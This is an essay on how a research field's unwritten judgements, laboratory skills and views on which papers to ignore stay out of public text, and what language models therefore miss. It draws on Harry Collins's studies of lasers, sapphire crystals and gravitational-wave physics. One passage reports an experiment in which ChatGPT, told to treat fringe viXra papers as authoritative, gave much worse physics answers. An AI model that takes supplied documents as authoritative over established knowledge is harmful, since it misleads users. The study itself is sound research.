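# What language models trained on public text miss about a research field's actual views

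## What a field believes and what it writes down

Researchers in every field hold opinions that appear in none of their papers, for instance that a much-cited result is shaky or that a once popular method is no longer worth using. Philosophers and sociologists of science have studied this unwritten judgement since the mid-twentieth century. It now matters in practice because many people ask large language models what researchers in a field think, and these AI systems start by learning from enormous quantities of written text.

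In late 2010, a physicist at an established university sent the sociologist Harry Collins a published paper arguing that LIGO, a detector for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time), could never work. One specialist called the paper "professionally done", but none of the ten who answered Collins's questions planned to study it further. Some of their reasons, such as a sense of which journals a physicist ought to have heard of, are not the kind that physicists state in papers. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* (2011), Collins adds that none of this shows the paper's physics is wrong.

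### Truth, belief and record

What is true, what researchers believe and what the texts contain can differ, though they are easily confused. A drug is safe or unsafe regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Specialists have opinions about its safety, and the mix of claims in the literature may not reflect either the facts or those opinions.

In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, told parliament that a large scientific literature alleged that the HIV drug AZT was dangerously toxic, and urged members to read it on the internet. That literature existed, but Collins recounts that by then mainstream specialists had virtually no disagreement about giving such drugs to pregnant women for a short time to keep them from passing HIV to their children. The only real controversy had been about long-term treatment. A small group of outsiders could no longer get into mainstream journals and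 kept publishing in fringe ones, and parliamentarians reading online had no good way to tell fringe papers from mainstream ones. In *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge*, Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017) repeat an estimate that the episode led to 10,000 avoidable deaths. They say the parliamentarians didn't know how credible specialists found a paper, which they treat as separate from whether its claims are true and its methods competent. They note that this credibility is not part of the paper, and that the published literature only rarely contains hints of it.

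Specialists were the better guide on AZT, but they aren't always. The historian Mary Jo Nye recounts in *Michael Polanyi (1891-1976)* that in 1921 Polanyi, then a physical chemist in Berlin, proposed that cellulose has a long-chain structure of high molecular weight. He was correct, but his group dropped the interpretation after other chemists in the city objected strongly. A poll of those chemists would have recorded their view accurately but given the wrong answer about cellulose. So a language model that departs from specialist opinion has failed to reproduce the field's view, but it isn't necessarily wrong about the world.

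Even a single author's published conclusion is an imperfect guide to what that author believes. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue from a case study of the physicist William H. Bragg that scientists may properly publish a main result they do not believe. The philosopher Plakias likewise holds that no norm requires authors to believe what they publish. Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, defends such a norm for certain claims, arguing that it benefits research overall. This dispute is about what authors ought to do. How often they publish claims they do not believe is an empirical question, and Plakias thinks it is probably sound to assume, as people ordinarily do, that authors believe the views they defend in print. The larger gaps between what researchers believe and what the published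 record shows probably come from what they leave unpublished.

### A field's view is a distribution

In the rest of this report, a field's view means the spread of opinions and degrees of confidence that its active researchers hold on a question, whether or not they have written them down. A summary like "the field thinks X" leaves out most of this. Suppose each researcher assigns a probability to a claim. The average is 0.5 if half of them say 0.95 and half say 0.05, but also if they all say 0.5. A newcomer would want to know whether the researchers disagree or are all undecided and waiting for data, and the average doesn't show which.

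Clearer Thinking, an organisation that reruns published psychology studies, asked academic psychologists about the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings fail when other researchers repeat the work. A strong majority thought the crisis was still going on, and most of that majority also thought the field had made substantial progress. Nearly a third saw a serious problem with little progress. Only 5% thought either that there had never been a problem or that psychologists had completely solved it. The median respondent expected 55% of new studies in top journals to replicate and thought 75% would in a healthy field. "Psychologists believe there is a replication crisis" is a fair summary of these answers, but it leaves out how much progress respondents saw and how many new studies they expected to replicate.

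Many of the opinions in such a spread are also second-hand. Polanyi described in *The Republic of Science* (1962) how each scientist can judge only a small area of work directly. Because these areas overlap, scientists can endorse one another's verdicts on work they have never examined. A thousand physicists may therefore agree on a point that only thirty of them have checked. This is a sensible way to run science, but the number of scientists who hold a belief overstates how many have judged it independently.

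### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi is better known for another idea, that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is that people can pick out a face they know among a million others, but usually cannot say how. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and thought that much of science passes from master to apprentice in this form, by demonstration and imitation. The slogan is not entirely clear, and Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether it means that nobody can ever put the knowledge into words, or only that nobody can put all of it into words at once.

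Collins split tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unsaid. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes one kind, relational tacit knowledge, as "tacit for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping it secret, or does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. For example, a cook might hand over a recipe without mentioning that the oven runs hot, but would say so if asked.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a physical rule for this balancing. A rider who tilts by an angle α should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. No human rides by calculating this, though a robot with fast enough reactions might.

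Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it only by living among the group's members. The Chicago Reference summary of Collins's 2010 book gives the example of riding a bicycle in traffic, which requires a cyclist to grasp what other road users expect. The rules of a language are another example. In research, the corresponding skill is knowing which papers one's colleagues ignore. Collins grades relational tacit knowledge as weak, somatic as medium and collective as strong, according to how hard each is to put into words, and stresses that most real skills mix all three.

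Critics have challenged both ends of this scheme. Thornton objects that Collins confuses knowledge with the task it is knowledge of. On Collins's account, a robot that rides a bicycle by following the formula makes human cycling "not quite so tacit after all", although nothing has changed in any human cyclist. The objection is useful for a question about written records because it separates whether something can be described at all from whether the people who know it can describe it, or ever have. Turner criticizes the collective kind in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that people who posit presuppositions shared by a group mistake a logical claim about what understanding requires for a factual claim about groups. Turner's alternative is still a social account of understanding, so on either view, reading alone is an unpromising way to pick up this sort of judgement.

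Philosophers of AI sometimes use "tacit knowledge" in a different sense. In *What Do Large Language Models Know*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. His definition concerns the structure of a system's internal states and how they cause its behaviour. A model could meet it without knowing a field's unwritten opinions.

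### The text that goes into a language model

Pretraining is the first of two main stages in building a language model. The model receives a very large body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, and which claims tend to appear in which settings. The procedure doesn't count how many people hold each view. If one enthusiast writes a hundred posts for a theory and ninety-nine sceptics write nothing, the training text contains a hundred posts for the theory and none against it. The model also learns that a physics journal and a hobbyist's blog contain different sorts of claim, so it does more than count posts, but it has to infer from other clues that the sceptics exist.

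A field's public record is everything it has put into openly readable text, including blog and forum posts, published peer reviews and transcripts of talks as well as papers, preprints and books. Developers collect much of their training text by copying the open web, which includes all of these. Few leading developers now publish a full list of what they use. The Pile, a training collection that the research group EleutherAI released with full documentation in 2020, contained Stack Exchange answers, Hacker News threads, YouTube subtitles and programmers' chat logs alongside scientific papers. A complaint about a method may well have reached a model through a forum even if no journal printed it.

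In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) discusses a popular explanation of ChatGPT which said that the system had processed "the sum total of human knowledge". Collins calls this a common mistake, in which the writer confused human knowledge with what is on the internet. Corridor talk, private email and the discussion after a seminar are mostly not on the internet.

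Pretraining text also stops at some date, called the training cutoff, which was in 2021 for the version of ChatGPT that Collins discussed. Newer models have later cutoffs, and many can search the web for recent pages while they answer, but a search engine finds only what somebody has posted. Researchers in a field can change their minds at a spring workshop and publish nothing about it until the winter, and for those months even the latest page on the web is out of date.

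Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers write example answers for it to imitate, have people rank alternative answers, and train it further on the rankings and on tasks. Collins describes this as socialising the machine after the fact. Post-training affects which of the many voices in the pretraining text the assistant uses by default. If specialists write or rank the answers, it can also add knowledge that isn't on any web page.

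Documents that a user or company supplies later can outweigh both stages. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave a version of ChatGPT ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, a repository for alternative physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists marked its answers to eleven basic questions out of ten. The marks were between 6 and 10 without the papers and 2 or lower with them, though the answers were just as fluent.

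### Four ways a view stays out of the record

Some of what a field knows goes unwritten because nobody can put it into words. Somatic skill is the clearest example, but some collective judgement is like this too. One of the physicists who looked at the anti-LIGO paper said that its abstract was "protesting too much", which describes a reaction but doesn't give anyone else a rule for when to have it.

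Insiders rarely write down what every insider knows. In Marginal Revolution's *What does it mean to understand how a scientific literature is put together?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen lists things that a literature seldom spells out, including why researchers stopped taking certain papers seriously and what sort of result would change their minds. He notes that outright refutations of the abandoned papers generally do not exist. Collins and colleagues found a simpler example when they asked several models whether LIGO-type detectors could pick up an unusual, symmetrical "breathing" wave. Some of the models' suggestions were bizarre to anyone who had worked with the experiment and knew, for instance, that a large interferometer cannot be turned to face another way. LIGO's arms are four kilometres long, so a physicist would hardly think the point worth a sentence. Collins and colleagues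 do not say how many models went wrong, and a model might have worked the point out from the published dimensions, so the example is mainly an illustration.

Researchers keep some opinions out of public text because of secrecy, tact or worry about their careers, though those opinions may still exist in writing. Reyes-Galindo, who co-wrote the 2017 note on credibility, once cited a well-cited 1978 acoustics article from a highly ranked journal. An anonymous referee advised against it because the article dealt with a "silly polemic" of the 1970s that a citation might revive. Reyes-Galindo and co-authors replaced the reference, so a reader of the final paper would see only a different citation. Collins and colleagues concede that this was one referee's opinion. Where a journal or conference publishes its reviews, a remark like that becomes public, and a model can learn from it.

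Sometimes a field's view is written down, but only in a small share of the pages. In a 2024 paper, Collins warns that outliers are often the most active people online, and that how often a view appears on the internet need not match its standing in society. According to the 2026 paper, this is less of a concern for technical subjects, because the mainstream dominates what is online about physics and models therefore give mainstream answers most of the time. The marks of 6 to 10 fit that, but the questions included whether gravitational waves exist, and physicists have written a great deal about that and agree. The marks are weak evidence of how models handle questions that most specialists have stopped writing about.

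Tacit knowledge and unwritten opinion overlap, because Collins's relational kind of tacit knowledge covers much of what people hold back or never think to mention. But unwritten opinion is the broader category. Most philosophers use "knowledge" only for things that are true, while an unwritten opinion can be a prejudice, a wrong guess or a 30% hunch and still be part of the field's view. Unwritten opinions are also often easy to express. A researcher who privately gives a rival's theory one chance in ten could write that in a single line.

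## Laboratory skill that papers leave out

Researchers can state a low opinion of a rival's theory in one line, but some of what they know about their equipment is much harder to write down. Sociologists have studied this knowledge mainly in experimental laboratories, where its absence has a visible effect. If a competent group follows the published instructions and its machine doesn't work, the instructions probably left something out.

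### Copying the TEA laser

In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by running them at higher pressure. But at higher pressure the electric discharge that excites the gas tends to collapse into a spark-like arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 by using very short pulses and sending them across the path of the laser beam. After two years of military secrecy it announced the device in early 1970, and physicists were soon calling it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The machine was small, its equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

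In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built TEA lasers or were trying to. Collins interviewed members of all seven, and later of five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique on. He found the British groups by asking each one who else was doing this work. As a check, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and went through grant applications. The questionnaire turned up three of the seven groups, the grant applications turned up four, and a search for papers citing the original articles turned up one.

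Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports. Several had tried, and they had plenty to read, since papers citing the original article were appearing at about thirteen a quarter. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who moved between them. Four of the twelve links Collins mapped involved somebody spending a long period at the other laboratory. Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser both failed.

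Visiting a laboratory with a working laser often wasn't enough either. Groups came home, failed to build one, and went back or telephoned. One British group built what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't make it work, and gave up. Part of the trouble was that the successful builders didn't understand their own lasers. One of them had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. In another case, the laboratory supplying the information gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each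 other.

The example Collins now uses to explain the study isn't in the 1974 paper. It concerns the wire, or lead, between the top electrode and a large capacitor, which stores the charge for each pulse. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a lead up to the electrode. This made the lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser needed a very sudden one. People who had visited a working laser built an awkward metal frame to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode. According to an earlier account by Collins, quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, the first builders did not necessarily know that the lead's inductance mattered. They copied a design in which the lead happened to be short. The circuit diagram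 was correct, but circuit diagrams don't usually show how far apart to put the parts.

The scientists who wrote the laser papers left some things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done the thing and never enough for anyone else to do it. The British universities saw one another as competitors, and one scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Visitors got honest answers to their questions but often didn't know what to ask. In the 2021 interview, Collins remembers the information in the journals as very good, which is hard to reconcile with what builders said in the 1970s, that the early articles would have misled more than they helped. So readers of the study can't cleanly separate what the builders were hiding from what they were unable to say. In a later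 reply to reviewers, Collins accepted that a lot of the builders' tacit knowledge was relational, meaning that somebody could have written it down.

The main result is also a little weaker than it sounds, because a phone call counted as contact, and a group that could phone somebody with a working laser had little reason to keep working from the papers. Collins didn't claim that building a working laser from print was impossible. He also warned that the field was probably unusually good for illustrating his thesis, because it was new and experimental, and its members had not learned the relevant skills as students.

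### The quality factor of sapphire

Collins found a much slower case in the 1990s among physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors. A crystal rings when struck, like a bell, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing dies away. Q = πfτ, where f is the frequency of the ringing and τ is the time the amplitude takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. The sapphire crystals in this case rang at around 40,000 vibrations a second, so a Q of 400 million corresponds to a τ of about 53 minutes. The physicists wanted mirrors made of a material with a very high Q because such mirrors would add less noise to the detector.

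For about twenty years, a team under Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University had been reporting quality factors (Qs) of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. The Russian figure was plausible because it broke no accepted theory and mistakes in this experiment nearly always lower the reading, since a crystal has many ways to lose energy and few ways to gain it by accident. But Western physicists wondered whether the Russians had better crystals, perhaps grown for military use, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up.

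In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading, but the Glasgow physicists came away certain that the Russian results were right because they had seen how carefully Checkhov worked. He left them a piece of sapphire, and in three weeks they tried twenty ways of suspending it without measuring a Q above 20 million. When they wrote to tell him, Checkhov checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. They still believed him. He came back in 1999 with another crystal, the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

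For most of a year, a group of specialists were sure of a result that they could not reproduce and had never seen anyone produce. Someone following the subject through its journals would probably have seen no sign of this.

In the experiment, the crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, an electric field sets it ringing, and a laser tracks the decay. The skill lies in stopping energy from leaking away through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out for two and a half hours before every run. Checkhov took about half that time and accepted a poorer vacuum, because most runs were exploratory and only the final measurement needed the best vacuum. He also hung the crystal on a very short thread, because a long thread has many natural frequencies close together, and if one of them is near the crystal's frequency, it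 drains energy from the crystal. He used fine Chinese silk instead of Glasgow's steel piano wire.

The silk thread needed the right amount of grease. Too little made it stick and slip, and too much let the crystal wobble. One Glasgow experimenter judged the amount by looking at the band the thread left on the crystal, and could say only that there was "a feel for what's enough". Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group took up the ear method and found by trial and error that some people's skin was too dry for it, so their notebook has entries about going back to "Fred-grease".

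The group thought that, above all, it had learned patience. Before Checkhov came, its members would get the same Q several times in a morning and take it to be the crystal's true value. Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days before believing such a figure. Papers rarely report how hard a measurement was, and Collins proposed that they should, for instance by stating how many runs the first success took and how many a success takes now.

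Some of the missing detail was already in print. Braginsky and two colleagues had published a book, available in English from 1985, in which one sentence recommends a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. A diagram in the book shows a very short thread, but Collins remarks that a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. A language model trained on that book would have both details in its training text, with little to show that they mattered more than the details around them.

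Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the twenty-year delay, but Western groups also had to decide whether the measurement was worth the trouble. Personal contact was not the only way to learn the method. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result using tungsten wire.

### Five reasons why knowledge goes unspoken

Collins used the sapphire case to classify what experimenters can learn from each other in person but not from a paper. He made this list some years before the division into relational, somatic and collective knowledge, and it is closer to what happens at the bench. It also fits the laser builders' experiences.

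| Collins's term | Why nobody says it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The person is keeping a trick of the trade secret, or the journal has no room for it | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | An experiment has countless variables, and the two sides are attending to different ones | The length of the thread holding the crystal |
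| Ostensive knowledge | Pointing or demonstrating conveys it, while words and pictures don't | How much grease is enough |
| Unrecognized knowledge | The person does something important without realising that it is important | The short lead on the early lasers |
| Uncognized or uncognizable knowledge | People do it without knowing how, and perhaps nobody will ever be able to spell it out | Forming acceptable sentences in one's first language |

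One detail can belong in several rows. Collins puts the grease under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognized knowledge. He found no uncognized knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already spoke the same language of science.

Whether interviews can fill the gap depends on why the knowledge was left out. A frank interview might bring out concealed knowledge, and it could resolve mismatched salience if the interviewer happened to ask about the right variable. But no survey of the first laser builders would have uncovered the short lead, because they didn't know it mattered. Someone with a private doubt about a colleague's result, by contrast, knows about the doubt and could report it.

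### Skills that a field can lose

If a skill passes only from person to person, it should disappear when practitioners stop training successors, even if every document survives. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made this argument about nuclear weapons design in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, using the history of the weapons' development and spread and designers' recollections of their work. They concluded that designers depend on knowledge "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the world would in an "important (though qualified) sense" have uninvented these weapons, and anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent them.

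This is a prediction about what would happen if design stopped, so the history can support it only indirectly. Some of the evidence also comes from designers, who have a professional interest in the view that documents cannot replace them. Still, the general mechanism is plausible, and the laser study supports it, because people who had the details but had never built a laser could not pass the skill on. A large literature about a technique therefore doesn't show that anyone can still carry it out.

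### How much published methods leave out

Sociologists chose to study the laser and the sapphire because copying them was hard, so these cases are weak evidence of how often papers omit something essential. Biologists have come across the same problem without looking for it. In *Sorting out the FACS* (2014), Hines and colleagues describe two laboratories on opposite coasts of the United States that were working together on human breast tissue. Both used a machine that sorts cells by fluorescent labels. Each got consistent results, but neither could match the other's, even though their methods, reagents and tissue seemed the same. The cause was easy to describe, but they found it only when scientists from the two laboratories did the experiment side by side. To separate the cells, one laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously, while the other rocked it gently for much longer.

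The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the experiments was described in enough detail for the team to design a protocol from the paper alone. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effects were public for only four experiments. The team therefore wrote to the original authors, who were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments and gave no help or never replied for 32%.

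In the end the team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, which was 26% of the experiments planned. That figure counts completed experiments whatever their results, and it doesn't measure tacit knowledge either, because poor documentation of methods was only one of several barriers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* also lists authors who did not share data or materials and experiments that ran into trouble once under way. The count of zero is better evidence, because these were prominent papers and their readers were professionals whose whole task was to repeat the work.

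Even a full protocol, written with the original paper in hand and checked by reviewers, can leave out something that researchers discover only when they run the experiment. The Reproducibility Project published reviewed protocols for experiments from 29 papers and finished the replications for 18. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* covers the other 11. Work on four of them stopped before producing any outcome, two gave incomplete outcomes because of unforeseen problems, and for five the team completed only some of the experiments. Some of the obstacles were ordinary technical problems that any laboratory might meet, so not all of these cases point to a missing skill.

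### Gap or delay

Much of this knowledge was eventually written down. The capacitor lead is now described in a public magazine interview, and at least one hobbyist who built a related laser advises keeping the high-voltage connections as short and wide as possible. Hackaday's *How About a Nice Cuppa TEA Laser* (2020) calls TEA lasers "dead easy to make". The comparison is loose, because the hobby versions use nitrogen or plain air and the lasers in Collins's study used carbon dioxide, but a type of device that professional physicists once failed to get working is now a weekend project with video instructions. A model trained on today's web could probably give better advice about the lead than the 1970 literature did.

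Published articles were already starting to include more practical detail in the early 1970s. One later article on the laser gave scale drawings, part numbers for the electronics and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university group that wanted to build the laser from this article first phoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the group decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium.

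Collins describes four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine, and not all of them leave a written record. Contact between laboratories can reveal what one side had hidden or never thought to mention. Scientists can also come to understand the procedure better and find out what they had been doing right. Both produce something a person could publish. But a skill can also spread by contact until everyone in the field has it, even though nobody can put it into words. Or a manufacturer can build the procedure into a machine that works at the turn of a key, so hardly anyone needs the skill and there is little reason to write it down.

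So for a particular technique the gap is often a delay, which can last a few months or twenty years. Collins says the gap doesn't close for a whole field as long as the science keeps moving, because new experiments keep arriving, and while nobody fully understands an experiment, some of the skill passes only in person. Collins and Thorne (2026) go further in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, writing that as a science develops, some of what is tacit becomes explicit, "but never all of it".

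These cases better support the weaker claim. They show that unwritten knowledge repeatedly turns up at the edge of what laboratories can do, but they can't show that some of it will never be written down, because nobody can list what a field's researchers have never put into words. The weaker claim still matters for language models. A model's answers will tend to be fairly good on the craft of settled techniques and bad on the craft of new ones, which is where researchers are most likely to want help. Better tools may shorten the delay before this knowledge is written down in some fields, as with software agents that rebuild details missing from machine-learning papers, but machine-learning experiments run on computers and involve no manual work such as greasing a thread.

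### Whether it was knowledge at all

The philosopher Tim Thornton makes the more basic objection that it is odd to say the early builders knew, even tacitly, that the length of the lead mattered if they had no idea that it did. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, he suggests that the successful short leads were just a by-product of copying, since nobody was responding to their length. Anyone who defends tacit knowledge has to show that it is both tacit and knowledge, and examples that clearly meet one condition tend not to clearly meet the other.

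Collins thinks philosophers should stop worrying about this puzzle. He holds that knowing something means being able to do something, so a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride it, whether or not they know how they do it. This view fits Checkhov well, because he adjusted what he did in response to what he saw. It fits the example of the lead less well, because the builders could make a working laser but could not have told a good change to the layout from one that would stop it working. Thornton seems to be right about that example. The disagreement matters less for what papers leave out, because a reader of the circuit diagram was missing the same fact whether or not anyone knew it.

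Turner's criticism of collective knowledge in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* makes little difference to the laboratory studies, because the skill that reached Glasgow came largely from one man over a few weeks.

The studies don't show how much of the learning took place in conversation and how much at the equipment. In an exchange with Thornton published as *A short email dialogue with Harry Collins* (2009), Collins said he would like to redo the laser study to find out, though he suspected that nobody could separate the two in practice. Thornton asked how a transcript of conversations recorded in a laboratory's coffee room would differ from a textbook. Collins replied that a newcomer learns by joining in, much as a child learns where the verb goes without hearing the rule. Newcomers notice, for example, how often their colleagues mention a particular source of noise in an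 apparatus, and whether their jokes about it are the kind people make about serious problems or silly ones. From this they learn whether the noise is a nuisance or fatal to the experiment.

A language model trained on enough coffee-room transcripts might pick up some of this, although Collins was sure that nobody could get it from books. Models do learn patterns in text such as how often people mention something and in what tone. But hardly any laboratory records these conversations, let alone publishes them.

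## How scientists decide which papers to ignore

Newcomers who listen in the coffee room also learn which papers their colleagues take seriously. Every field has competent published work that nobody has refuted but that specialists ignore. A paper's standing is how much specialists think it deserves their time.

### A paper against LIGO

In late 2010, Collins received a paper from a physicist he calls John Clapham. A detector like LIGO splits a laser beam, sends the halves along vacuum pipes, and compares them when they return. Clapham argued that a gravitational wave could have no effect unless the light was passing through a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass. If he was right, a billion-dollar international programme could never have succeeded.

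In *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, Collins (2014) used the paper to compare what experts and outsiders have to go on when they judge such claims. He emailed it to a dozen specialists, and ten replied. Five held or had once held prominent posts in the field, three were leading theorists, and two were more junior but well-established analysts. He told them he wanted to know only what they did with papers like this, not whether the argument was valid. Two had heard of the journal, *Progress in Physics*, and one had heard of Clapham. None knew the paper or meant to study it further, though two would have asked somebody else about it.

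The physicists gave overlapping reasons for ignoring Clapham's paper. Four complained about how often he cited his own papers and a few others from the same journal or equally obscure ones. One of them called the paper "only lightly coupled to the rest of reality". Several saw it as one more attack on relativity, a subject long past what Collins calls its sell-by date. A senior theorist had ignored such articles since the mid-1990s, and most physicists had stopped reading them decades earlier. Only one respondent thought he could reject the paper on purely technical grounds, because it disagreed with calculations he had done years before. Collins points out that those calculations assumed what Clapham was disputing. Nobody had time to check the paper, either. One respondent kept a folder of about 800 papers he had downloaded but not yet read.

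Collins listed eight reasons for ignoring the paper. The first is his own, based on how scientific training works, and the other seven came from the respondents' replies. He had studied these physicists since 1972, and he then asked which of these reasons he could have used himself.

| Ground for ignoring the paper | What an outsider would need in order to use it |
|---|---|
| Training had already turned the physicists' attention elsewhere | The same training |
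| Something about the style was wrong | A feel for the normal style, which nobody has turned into a rule |
| They had never heard of the journal | A sense of which journals a physicist ought to know |
| They had never heard of the author | A sense of which names a physicist ought to know |
| They had never come across this paper or similar ones by the author | A sense of which papers usually reach specialists |
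| The author had achieved little in science | A standard for what counts as achievement |
| The same few people wrote for the journal and cited one another | A count of names and citations, and some idea of how many is too many |
| It was a typical attack on relativity | Enough time around physicists to know that they gave up on the subject long ago |

Collins could have used only the last ground with any confidence. One reader of his draft pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did, so he couldn't be confident in the seventh, even though it looks easy to measure.

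Ten emails are a small sample, and people who dismiss a paper in a minute may work out their reasons only when asked. The physicists' behaviour before Collins wrote to them is better evidence. Clapham had put more than 50 papers on arXiv, the server where physicists post work before journals publish it, and nine of the ten physicists had never heard of any in which he criticised LIGO. His latest 40 papers were all in "general physics", a category that physicists generally take less seriously.

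Some of the grounds for ignoring a paper are also less private than Collins's argument requires. One respondent learned of the journal's small circle of authors by skimming its website, as any outsider could. But a very experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags".

The respondents knew they might be wrong. One mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein", and another said it would take an enormous effort to find out whether they were wrong. Collins thinks funding decisions needn't wait for that. He imagines asking Clapham to set policy without knowing his own side of the dispute, and supposes that even Clapham would leave the detector programme as it was.

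### Joseph Weber's late papers

Unlike Clapham, who was a stranger to the specialists, Joseph Weber had founded their field. Even so, most of them had stopped believing his reported detections of gravitational waves by about 1975. Because of his reputation, scientists still responded to his claims twice after that. Physicists published refutations when his claims about the sensitivity of his detectors threatened LIGO's funding, and neutrino researchers looked seriously at a related idea of his before rejecting it.

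In 1996 Weber and a co-author published a paper linking pulses in his kind of detector to gamma-ray bursts, which are flashes of high-energy radiation from space. Collins and colleagues say in the 2017 note on credibility that the result, if correct, would have deserved a Nobel Prize. When Collins asked around the field in the late 1990s, he found no one who had read the paper. An outsider looking for specialists' objections would have found none, because the specialists hadn't bothered to write any.

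A 1989 paper drew more response. It reported signals from one of Weber's detectors and another in Rome around the time of a supernova seen in 1987. Under the accepted theory of those detectors, the explosion would have had to turn about 2,400 times the mass of the Sun entirely into gravitational waves to produce them. By August 2015 the paper had 67 citations on Google Scholar, including at least one from an article that physicists wrote purely to damage its credibility.

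### What a reader can learn from the papers alone

Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans use the term primary source knowledge for what people can learn by reading a field's journals without belonging to it. The 2017 note tested the limits of this knowledge by using software in place of a diligent reader. arXiv runs submissions through two filters before human moderators decide what to post. One compares a paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities. The other analyzes the author's use of very common words, which also distinguishes insiders from outsiders. In the year to July 2015, moderators rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the filters had flagged 88% of the rejected papers that they could process.

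The filters would have flagged Clapham's paper, but they passed Weber's from 1996. They flagged nothing in the supernova paper except some doubt about its category, and they would have accepted the 1978 acoustics article that a referee had asked Reyes-Galindo to stop citing. The remaining example is a 2015 paper that returned to an old dispute about Casimir forces, the tiny forces between surfaces very close together. An expert described the usual reaction to such papers as "oh no, not this again", and added that the papers were technically correct.

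So the software could pick out an outsider's writing, but not the work of an insider whom other insiders had stopped believing. The evidence is thin, because Collins and Reyes-Galindo chose the four papers already knowing their reputations, and some physicists still thought well of the Casimir work. The filters also processed only the paper itself, whereas a language model's training text may include whatever anyone wrote about the paper afterwards. The note predicts that systems with more information would do better.

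### Judgements that people learn by talking

Collins and Thorne use the case of the fringe paper to make an argument about language models. When an idea is new, almost nobody has written about it. Specialists first debate it in conversation, in small groups whose members know one another. Collins and Thorne count email between people who have already met as part of this conversation. Most new ideas get no further. Those that survive gain agreement, and a large and fairly consistent literature develops around them. Physicists acquire their collective tacit knowledge of which work to take seriously by talking in these small groups.

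Language models don't take part in these discussions. Collins and Thorne conclude that a model can copy specialists' judgements of standing only after somebody has written them down. Its answers should be sound on questions that a field has settled, and least reliable on new claims, where the little text that exists is conflicting.

Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on" similar judgements from text alone, because the mainstream literature rarely mentions fringe ideas. But every radical idea is rare at first, and a system that equated rare with worthless would reject all of them. Physicists briefly consider some wild proposals, especially from people who have earned respect, as Weber had. Collins and Thorne also accept that models could learn from recorded speech, but they think the speech would have to be presented in a structured way, much as a field is introduced to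 an apprentice. After 45 years around gravitational-wave physicists, Collins says he still lacks the general physics training they had before they specialised.

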